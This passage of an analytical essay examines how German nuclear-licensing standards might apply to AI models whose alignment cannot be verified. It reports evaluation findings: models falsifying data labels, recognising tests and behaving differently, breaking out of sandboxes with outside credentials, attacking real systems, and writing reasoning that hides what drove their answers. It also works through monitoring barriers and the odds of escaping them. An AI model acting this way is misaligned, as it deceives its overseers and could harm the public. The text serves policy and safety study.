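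The bound also applies only to the situations from which the testers drew their sample. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times, and the model falsified data labels in 17 runs. Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. Those 20,000 runs give an upper bound of about 1.5 in 10,000, but only for this task with this explanation.

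### When the model recognises the test

The calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, undermines this assumption. Suppose a model recognises half of the 10,000 tests and behaves well in those regardless of what it would do in use. Only the other 5,000 runs then count, and the bound doubles to about 6 in 10,000, or 600 failures a day. If the model recognises all of them, the tests provide no bound. Recognition probably isn't random. A contrived, high-stakes scenario may be easier to spot than an ordinary request, so the most important tests may be the least informative.

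Apollo found written signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum setting. The figure for an older model, GPT-5.5, was 27.7 per cent at the high setting. Given this awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against alignment.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often reasoned that AISI's exercise might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it rightly believes they are fake, the 60 bad runs are weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. But AISI could not be sure of this. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before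 acting outside their task.

OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by starting from 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the last step and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending with simulated tools. An AI monitor then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's. Another AI model, asked to pick the real ending from a pair, chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

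Even so, Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. In cases where neither model voiced a suspicion, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer of these serious flags than Sol. The improvement therefore does not depend on Astra's stated suspicions, although it could depend on unstated ones. The remaining rate of 34 in 54,218 is not negligible, since it would mean about 630 flagged actions per million tasks if use outside the company resembled use inside it.

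Newer results support the same conclusion. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which, according to Anthropic, makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

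### Reading the written reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This lets testers distinguish cases that look the same from outside. For example, if a model does badly at a task, its chain of thought may show whether it tried and failed or did not try. But testers can rely on the chain of thought only if it contains the reasoning that drives the model's actions.

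To check this, OpenAI had a second model read Astra's reasoning and answer questions about what Astra had done. In some tests, the experimenters changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and the second model had to tell whether the change had influenced the answer. When it saw only the reasoning, the second model did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, and was mostly due to Astra writing shorter reasoning that left out information the second model needed. In one set of health questions, the gap remained even when Astra wrote more. The change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the change.

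Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that a model may now be able to manage tasks about ten times as long this way. OpenAI warns that if the trend continues in later models, it would soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text, so the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

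OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents Astra as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. The difficulty of monitoring Astra weakens the evidence that it is better aligned. In the simulation with past coding tasks, OpenAI judged misalignment from the chain of thought, so part of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less of its misalignment. This probably does not explain the whole drop, because the tests that measure Astra's actions rather than its written output also show large improvements.

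Some experts expect written reasoning to become even less useful. Astra uses a "looped" architecture, which can repeat internal computation before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety researchers worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. OpenAI is fairly sure that the architecture did not cause Astra's increased control over its reasoning, but is still looking for the cause.

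### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to identify what a model's internal activity represents, so that they need not trust what it writes. Anthropic applies such tools to evaluation awareness, a model's awareness that it is being tested. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator uses them to review each transcript from an automated audit. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the internal readings link awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of its transcripts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 36 per cent, Mythos 5.1 in 35 per cent and Opus 5 in 32 per cent.

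Unlike the other methods, this can detect suspicions that a model never writes down. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the audit's results for the effect. Researchers could try to suppress the internal signal for "this is a test" and rerun the scenario, but they would then be testing an altered model and would have to show that the change affected nothing else.

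Interpretability is also better at finding known patterns than at ruling out unknown ones. If researchers look for signs of deception and find none, the model may be honest, or it may represent deception in a way their tools miss. An authority could use signs of deception as a reason to investigate, but it could not yet treat a failure to find them as proof of alignment.

### Anthropic's argument from several claims

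No single method is enough, so a developer has to argue from all of them together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to a safety case. It defends eight main claims about misalignment, several of which could be true even if the model were misaligned. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they would struggle to do great harm unnoticed even if they tried. Others are that safeguards would probably stop certain kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

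The central claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four arguments support it, though Anthropic concludes from each one alone only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They rest on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the training of the models in question, and the alignment assessment. As with the collider's safety arguments, their combined strength depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of misalignment start out even and each argument divides them by three. If the four arguments are independent, together they bring the odds to 81 to 1 against misalignment, a probability of about 1.2 per cent.

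If all four share a weakness, the later ones add little, and the odds may stay near 3 to 1 against, or 25 per cent. Evaluation awareness could be such a weakness, because it may have distorted both the assessment of the new models and the experience with the old ones. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. It also thinks capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. According to the report, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if this unnoticed misalignment does exist.

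Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic said that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low", even though, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model had the best scores so far on an audit with thousands of simulated scenarios. The unchanged rating is consistent with those scores, because an incident that the tests did not predict is a reason to trust good test scores less.

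Outside testing does not necessarily confirm such a rating either. METR (2026), a research organisation that Anthropic names among its external evaluators, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days. It examined whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research and stated that it did not assess alignment. An authority also cannot tell from words like "low" and "somewhat likely" whether Anthropic means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

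### Whether experts take the danger seriously

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest joint assessment of the evidence. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content. One finding, given in the press release (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*), is that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

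The contributors disagree about how worrying this is. Among them, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology" and consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can restrict what an AI system is allowed to do, as they do with other unreliable machines, without first proving that it is aligned. Hinton's side would answer that restrictions may fail against a system more capable than the people who set them. The tests described above cannot settle the disagreement, because no test can safely reproduce such a catastrophe.

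Researchers treat the danger as a subject for investigation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists assessing loss-of-control risk and verifying that a system works as specified. Their inclusion does not show that a catastrophe is probable, and some scientists may support the research because they expect it to be reassuring.

The main difference from the black holes in the collider case is that people have observed some of the early steps. Models have broken rules to complete a task, recognised when they were being tested and, at Hugging Face, attacked real systems. Nobody has observed a model pursuing a hidden aim of its own on a scale that threatens many lives, and the sceptics doubt that the observed failures will lead to that. Experts disagree about how likely the later steps are, and no accepted method gives a probability for them.

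## How each tier would decide on an AI system whose alignment cannot be verified

No German authority licenses AI models, so this section uses a hypothetical case. Suppose parliament passed a law, modelled on section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, that required a licence to run or offer a highly capable model. Parliament would still have to choose which of the three phrases should set the required precaution. No court seems to have decided a comparable case, so applying the Kalkar tiers to such a model is an inference from the German decisions.

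Two publications come fairly close to addressing this question. A report from BASE, the federal office that licenses storage halls for spent fuel, covers the state of science and technology for AI in safety-relevant uses, in nuclear technology and elsewhere. It also covers ways of qualifying such software, meaning showing that it is fit for a safety task. An operator who wanted a neural network to help control a reactor would presumably have to satisfy section 7, so the highest tier can already apply to some AI. But such a network has one narrow task, and engineers can back it up with a simpler device. *Digitales Risiko* (Klaus 2025), a dissertation on risk-based regulation in EU digital law, also deals with general-purpose models, but its benchmark is the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, a product-safety law.

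### One application, three decisions

The developer wants to offer a model that can work alone for several days, write and run software, and use the internet with customers' passwords. It expects ten million users. The file contains results from 50,000 simulated tasks without a serious violation, samples of the model's written reasoning, readings of its internal activity and a safety case. The developer admits that the model often recognises tests and that nobody has a method to show how it behaves when it believes it is unobserved. Outside testers agree on both points. The file contains no evidence that the model is misaligned.

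Under the generally recognised rules of technology, the official finds out what most developers of such models accept and have used successfully. Suppose twelve companies build comparable models and nine of them run roughly the tests in the file. The applicant passes, and the official does not have to decide whether those tests prove enough. Recognised rules may be hard to find, since a six-month-old test has little record of successful use. That would not help an opponent, because a standard based on accepted practice cannot require more than that practice includes.

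Under the state of the art, the official has to look at the other three companies, which also measure how much a model's awareness that it is being tested changes its decisions. If experiments have shown that this method works, the official can require it even though most of the industry doesn't use it. The applicant repeats its audit with the new method, gets a slightly worse but still acceptable score, and receives the licence. Nobody can require the applicant to verify alignment, because no company or laboratory knows how.

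A practice-based law would usually also let the authority act against an established danger, as the Federal Immission Control Act does for industrial plants. The authority could use that power to stop a model that had already attacked outside systems in ordinary use. In this application the harm is only suspected, so the power does not apply.

Under the state of science and technology standard, the authority starts from the possible harm. Its experts say that a misaligned model with these abilities might copy itself to rented computers and attack hospitals and power grids. The authority then asks what would practically exclude this. Suppose the experts answer that it would take either reliable evidence that the model is aligned or barriers that would hold even if it were not. The file contains neither. The tests are not reliable evidence, for the reason the developer itself gives, and the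 only barrier is the usual monitoring. Under the feasibility rule in the Kalkar decision, the developer cannot defend itself by saying that nobody could do better, so the authority refuses the licence.

| Standard | What the official finds out | What the developer must add | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | What most developers do | Nothing | Licence |
| State of the art | What the most advanced proven methods are | The newer measurement of test awareness | Licence |
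| State of science and technology | What would practically exclude the harm | Reliable evidence of alignment, or barriers that hold without it | Refusal |

A developer's lawyer would dispute almost every step of the last decision.

### The claim that the doubt is only residual risk

The lawyer could begin with the Kalkar decision's argument that scientific knowledge is only approximate. Nobody can be certain how a steel vessel or an AI model will behave, so on this argument unverifiable alignment would be the ordinary residual risk of a new technology.

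In nuclear law, though, residual risk is what remains after the necessary precautions, and the Wyhl judgment required precautions against harm that people suspect because of gaps in knowledge. The collider order of the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) leads to a similar result. The court reserved residual risk for hypothetical events beyond reasonable doubt, and it judged what is reasonable by the premises that science currently treats as established. Where many people could die or be seriously injured, the state's duty to protect begins, in principle, once somebody recognises in advance a tendency towards the harm. The attack on Hugging Face makes such a tendency at least arguable.

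Sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object that the later steps towards a catastrophe are speculative. Whether the collider order supports them depends on which catastrophe the opponents of the licence describe. The judges rejected scenarios that are devised for one particular project and that nobody can check independently. A warning that the model will outwit humanity and kill everyone could fail for this reason. A warning that it could use stolen passwords to shut down hospital computers is more likely to succeed, because its steps are specific and testers can try most of them in a simulation. Opponents would therefore do better to warn of the smaller catastrophe, which would be sufficient because section 7 requires precaution against any harm to life.

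Most physicists denied that the black holes were dangerous at all, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on restrictions to keep AI systems under control. Their argument is about which precautions work, and an applicant can make it in a licensing procedure by showing that the restrictions are good enough. The argument does not make the danger a residual risk before anyone has examined the restrictions.

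### When scientists have not settled what is necessary

The developer has a better argument about the word "necessary". In the invented example of the pressure vessel, laboratories could name the depth at which a crack becomes dangerous. Alignment researchers have not agreed on what to measure, which test to use, or how much proof is needed. Without a scientific answer to apply, the official will probably ask what good developers do. The highest tier would then lead to the same decision as the lower ones.

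But scientists can know that evidence is too weak before they know what evidence would be strong enough. At best, 50,000 clean tests show that serious violations occur in fewer than about 6 in 100,000 tasks. If ten million users each set the model one task a day, there could still be up to about 600 violations a day. Even this figure assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests, which the developer concedes it cannot show. This is enough to reject the file as it stands, even without a finished theory of alignment.

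Reactor engineers also had to make decisions before they understood their subject well. GRS describes this history in its half of a 2002 joint report with the lawyer Gerhard Roller, *Risikovorsorge außerhalb des Störfallspektrums* ("Precaution beyond the range of design accidents"). In the 1960s, engineers designed plants around the "greatest assumed accident" because they knew too little about how causes and effects interact in a complicated accident.

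If an authority likewise assumed that the model was misaligned, the highest tier would still impose some requirements even while alignment research remains unsettled. Defining the assumed accident would be hard, however. A reactor contains a known amount of fuel and heat, but nobody has a comparable upper limit for what a general-purpose model might attempt, and its abilities may exceed those found in testing.

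Part of the objection therefore remains. A developer can reasonably ask what evidence would earn the licence. If the authority cannot name any, the test works as a ban that parliament never openly adopted. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted open wording because officials and judges would give it content over time. For AI, the authority could publish what evidence it would accept, for example a method that reliably finds misalignment that researchers have deliberately planted in sample models. Whoever drafts these criteria would have great influence, as the reactor experts did when they wrote the nuclear rules. If only the large developers have the necessary knowledge, their practice may become the standard anyway.

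### A government that wants to grant the licence

Suppose the government favours the model because it fears losing investment to other countries. A minister could collect the reports, find the optimistic experts more convincing, approve the application and rely on the executive assessment prerogative in court. On this view, the strict wording does not protect anyone from a government determined to approve the model.

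Judges would still check how the ministry had investigated the risks. They could overturn an AI licence, as happened with the Brunsbüttel licence, if, for instance, the ministry's file did not address a published method by which models escape from isolated computers.

Rülle-Hengesbach, the lawyer for residents near Biblis B, argued that the prerogative did not apply at all. The Hessian ministry had noted internally in 2005 that the reactor "of course" did not meet the current state of science and technology. She concluded that the parties agreed on the facts and disputed only their legal consequences, which the court had to decide in full. Her role gave her an interest in this reading, and she was trying to end an existing licence. But the argument might work better against the AI application, because the developer, the testers and the authority all agree that nobody can verify alignment.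 Judges would arguably then have to decide, as a matter of legal interpretation, whether a law that requires the necessary precaution allows such a model to run.

A careful minister would avoid this dispute by finding that the barriers around the model practically exclude harm even if the model is misaligned. This finding would be a scientific assessment, so the prerogative would protect it. In 1989 the Federal Administrative Court also applied the prerogative to protection against sabotage and other interference by third parties, according to the court letter that Rülle-Hengesbach quotes.

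A government that wanted to allow the system could therefore probably do so if it had tenable reasons for trusting the barriers. Lost investment would not be such a reason, because on Rülle-Hengesbach's reading of the Kalkar decision, an operator's economic interests cannot prevent the refusal of an operating licence. The government's position would be weaker if it had financed the model or used it in its own offices, because the collider order requires the state not to create such a risk itself.

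The government could also ask parliament to replace the phrase with "state of the art". This may be easier than defending a doubtful licence in court, and parliament would have to take public responsibility for the lower standard. Parliament's duty to protect would still apply, but judges review compliance with it less strictly than compliance with a licensing condition.

It is less clear who could sue if the ministry made a mistake. The neighbour at Brunsbüttel had a claim because he lived within reach of the radiation, but the harm an AI model could cause is not limited to the area around it. A court could let almost anybody sue, or it could require each claimant to show a particular exposure, for instance as a patient in a hospital whose computers the model could access. If it rejected both options, hardly anyone could challenge the ministry's assessment in court.

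### Whether the test would ban all advanced AI

Developers could also invoke the Kalkar decision's warning against demanding absolute certainty. They could argue that requiring proof of alignment is such a demand, since no capable model can meet it today and perhaps none ever will.

But the developer only has to exclude harm practically, which is much easier for some AI systems than for others. A program that sorts post or recognises tumours on X-rays may make serious mistakes, but it cannot rent computers or attack a power grid. Its developer has to show a low rate of mistakes and does not have to prove anything about hidden aims. Unverified alignment matters only if the system could do great harm by pursuing the wrong aim and nothing else would reliably stop it.

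For the most capable models offered without strong barriers, the objection is correct, since the test would amount to a moratorium. The Kalkar judges accepted that possibility for breeder reactors. Waiting can also lead to deaths, for example if the model would have helped to develop a medicine. Marburger wanted to count the risk of doing without a technology, but section 7(2) no. 3 does not allow the authority to weigh that risk against the danger. Parliament has to do so when it decides which systems need a licence.

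A harder problem is that a law licensing only finished, verified models would prevent the work that might make verification possible, because researchers cannot learn much about a model they may not run. The Bundesverfassungsgericht recognised the same problem for basic research in its collider order, where it wrote that the state's duty to investigate risks must not go so far that it harms the freedom of research.

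Licensing in steps, as the authorities did with nuclear reactors, may be a way round this. The Kalkar plant was a prototype, and the Federal Constitutional Court relied on this when it found that parliament did not yet have to examine the consequences of a whole breeder industry. Building one plant was not a decision to use the technology on a large scale. An authority could similarly license a model for research in one closed computing centre and decide on public release later. It would need to examine the research stage carefully too, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation and had no ordinary customers.

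### Barriers in place of proof

The objection that changes the result most is that section 7 requires precaution against harm, not proof of alignment. On this reading, a developer should get a licence without proving alignment if other barriers would stop a misaligned model from doing serious harm.

Nuclear practice supports this reading. GRS explains in its joint report with Roller that the technical rules describe particular designs but allow equivalent solutions, so experts assess older and newer plants by the underlying safety requirements.

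German reactors depend on several barriers. The Brunsbüttel case involved four safety levels, and engineers added the fourth after the other three. In the 1970s the Reactor Safety Commission recommended designing plants to withstand aircraft crashes and external explosions, although it considered such events too rare to list as ordinary design accidents. After Chernobyl, operators also introduced emergency measures for when the safety systems fail.

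The model's developer could build comparable levels without anyone knowing the model's goals. The developer could run the model on computers without an internet connection, let it act only through a narrow set of commands, have a person approve each risky step, and shut it down at the first sign of an attack.

But a misaligned model may keep looking for gaps in a barrier. Suppose the barrier stops 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts. A model that can try 10,000 times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If every failed attempt sets off an alarm and the developer shuts the model down at once, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. Immediate shutdown therefore matters more than a slightly better barrier. But a popular model runs in many copies, and if 1,000 of them each make one attempt before anyone reacts, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 10 per cent. These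 figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the model does not learn in advance how the alarm works.

An authority would therefore have to test the barriers by letting skilled people, and perhaps other models, try to break them. A control that stops an average model may do little against one that can find unknown software faults. A reactor crew may still have time to prevent a core melt after the safety systems fail, but a developer may have no way to recall a model once it has copied itself elsewhere.

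The decision then depends mainly on the use the developer applies for. The table assumes the same model throughout. "Weights" are the stored numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it.

| Requested use | What a misaligned model might do | What could support a licence | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public agent with internet access and customers' passwords | Attack outside systems and copy itself | Evidence of alignment, or barriers that hold against a skilled attacker | Refusal |
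| Drafting letters without tools, with a clerk checking each one | Mislead the clerk | Evidence that the checks work and that the model cannot reach other systems | Licence |
| Research in one isolated computing centre | Try to escape or sabotage experiments | Isolation that attackers have tested, and immediate shutdown | Licence for a limited period |
| Publishing the weights | The same as the public agent, but nobody can shut it down | Evidence of alignment that also covers later changes by others | Refusal |

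Even the second use is safe only within limits, because ten million clerks who trust the same model could all be misled in the same direction.

Given the argument about barriers, unverifiable alignment does not always lead to refusal under the science-based tier. The developer should be allowed to count alignment as a precaution only if it can support the claim that the model is aligned. Otherwise, its other precautions must be enough by themselves. Under a practice-based tier, the authority compares the barriers with those of other good developers. Under the science-based tier, it asks whether the barriers would stop the model and refuses the licence if they would not, even if they are the best in the industry.

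### A known hazard or a disputed one

The collider order distinguishes accepted hazards, such as radioactivity, from disputed ones, such as the black holes. Much of the disagreement about AI comes from people differing over which kind of hazard it is.

Misaligned behaviour has features of both radioactivity and black holes. Researchers have produced and measured it in many models, so its existence, unlike that of the black holes, is not in dispute. But physicians understand how radioactivity kills and roughly what dose is fatal, whereas no one knows how much misalignment, combined with which abilities, would lead to mass deaths. A judge who focuses on the observed behaviour will probably follow Wyhl and treat the missing knowledge as a reason for precaution, while one who focuses on the unobserved catastrophe may want the opponents to explain in detail how it would happen.

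The opponents can influence this choice by what they investigate. If testers showed that a model with ordinary internet access could carry out each stage of an attack on a copy of a hospital network, the hazard would be hard to deny, and the only remaining question would be whether anything stops the model from starting such an attack. The developer could strengthen its position by showing that the model cannot complete one of the stages, which may be easier than proving that it would never attempt the attack.

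### Who has to prove what

Suppose an authority has studied all the evidence and thinks the model is as likely to be safe enough as not. Under section 7 it must refuse the licence, because the applicant has not shown that the necessary precaution exists. If the model is already on the market under a law without licensing, the authority needs grounds to intervene. An even balance may not be enough, and the model would then stay on the market. The evidence about a system whose alignment nobody can verify will often remain inconclusive, so the burden of proof may matter more than the choice between "science" and "art".

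Nuclear regulators have argued about this for plants already running. Jörg Martin, a lawyer at the Hessian nuclear authority, asked in a 2000 paper, which Rülle-Hengesbach quotes in her brief, whether anyone would want to keep a nuclear plant running when it might just as well lack the required safety. He added that, after a serious accident, uncertainty about who had to prove what would hardly excuse an authority that had suspected a danger and done nothing. His argument gives officials a good reason to act on suspicion, but it leaves open how strong the suspicion must be before they may shut down something a company has lawfully built.

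A new AI law would face this problem immediately, since millions of people already use capable models. Parliament could require licences only for new models, but existing ones would then keep running without the proof required of new ones. It could instead set a deadline for developers to apply for licences for every model in use. Shutting down a service that hospitals and companies depend on might itself cause harm, so the authority would need to plan for refusing a licence as grid operators plan for losing a power station.

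### What experience can prove

Developers might object that a strict test would treat them less fairly than reactor law treated the nuclear industry. Germany licensed its first reactors with little operating experience. The GRS history with Roller reports that an early specialist, Smidt, expected accident analysis to become more detailed as experience grew, and it did. Developers might argue that they should be able to learn from running AI systems, as engineers learned from running reactors.

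The comparison is partly fair. The first applicants could not have supplied the risk studies of 1979 and 1989, and licensing authorities did not demand them. But early reactor engineers worked with tested materials, a physical theory of fission and a containment building, which could limit the spread of radiation even if they were badly wrong about how an accident would begin. A developer that offers its model over the internet gives up equivalent containment.

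AI provides much more data than reactors do in some respects. All German reactors together produced a few hundred reactor-years of operation, while a popular model may complete more tasks in one day than testers could examine in a year. This is good evidence about common mistakes but poor evidence about a model that would do harm only when a rare opportunity came, because its record would look clean until then. Developers also replace their models after months, whereas a reactor runs for decades with much the same equipment, so it is unclear how far experience with an old model still counts. If the new model can do things the old one could not, the old one may have behaved well only because it lacked the means to do harm.

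An authority could accept experience as evidence if the developer increased the model's powers slowly. It might first allow a thousand customers to use the model without giving it access to passwords, then allow limited access, and extend the licence only after outsiders had examined the incidents. Later applications would then have better evidence than any simulation could provide. The method works for hazards that cause small failures first, which is true of careless models but may not be true of deceptive ones.

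### Without a licensing law, and against models from abroad

All these decisions presuppose a law under which an authority can refuse approval before release. Klaus finds, however, that the EU's data protection regulation, AI Act and Digital Services Act overall reject prior approval by public authorities and favour organisational duties over substantive standards. He also criticises contradictions in how this approach treats high risks, given the state's duties to protect. Merely writing "state of science and technology" into the AI Act would therefore change less than it seems, because a developer would judge its own compliance with the stricter standard, and an authority would usually examine that judgement only after something had gone wrong.

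A citizen could hardly force the state to require a licence. The Kalkar decision left such fundamental choices to parliament. Under the collider order, the state breaches its duty to protect only if it has done nothing, or if its measures are wholly unsuitable, completely inadequate or far short of what is needed. A government could point to the AI Act, the reports that developers must send to the AI Office and the Commission's power to withdraw a model. A claimant would have to show that these measures are close to useless against loss of control. An EU regulation may also leave Germany little room for stricter rules.

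Most of the laboratories that build the leading models are in the United States and China, where even a strict German licensing law would not apply. The authority could forbid a company to offer its model in Germany and stop German companies from using it, which would reduce the harm the model could do with German passwords and on German computers. But refusing a licence would not prevent the model from being built, as it would a reactor, because the model could still be trained abroad. If it escaped there, it could attack German networks over the internet.

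The Bundesverfassungsgericht expressly left open whether the state must protect its citizens when the alleged danger comes from an international organisation to which Germany belongs. Germany had a vote in CERN's council but has none in a private company in California, so any duty to protect could probably extend only to diplomacy, trade rules and preparation for attacks. A refusal by the whole EU would have some influence on foreign developers, because they would lose many European customers. A developer that expects a decisive advantage from its model might accept that loss.
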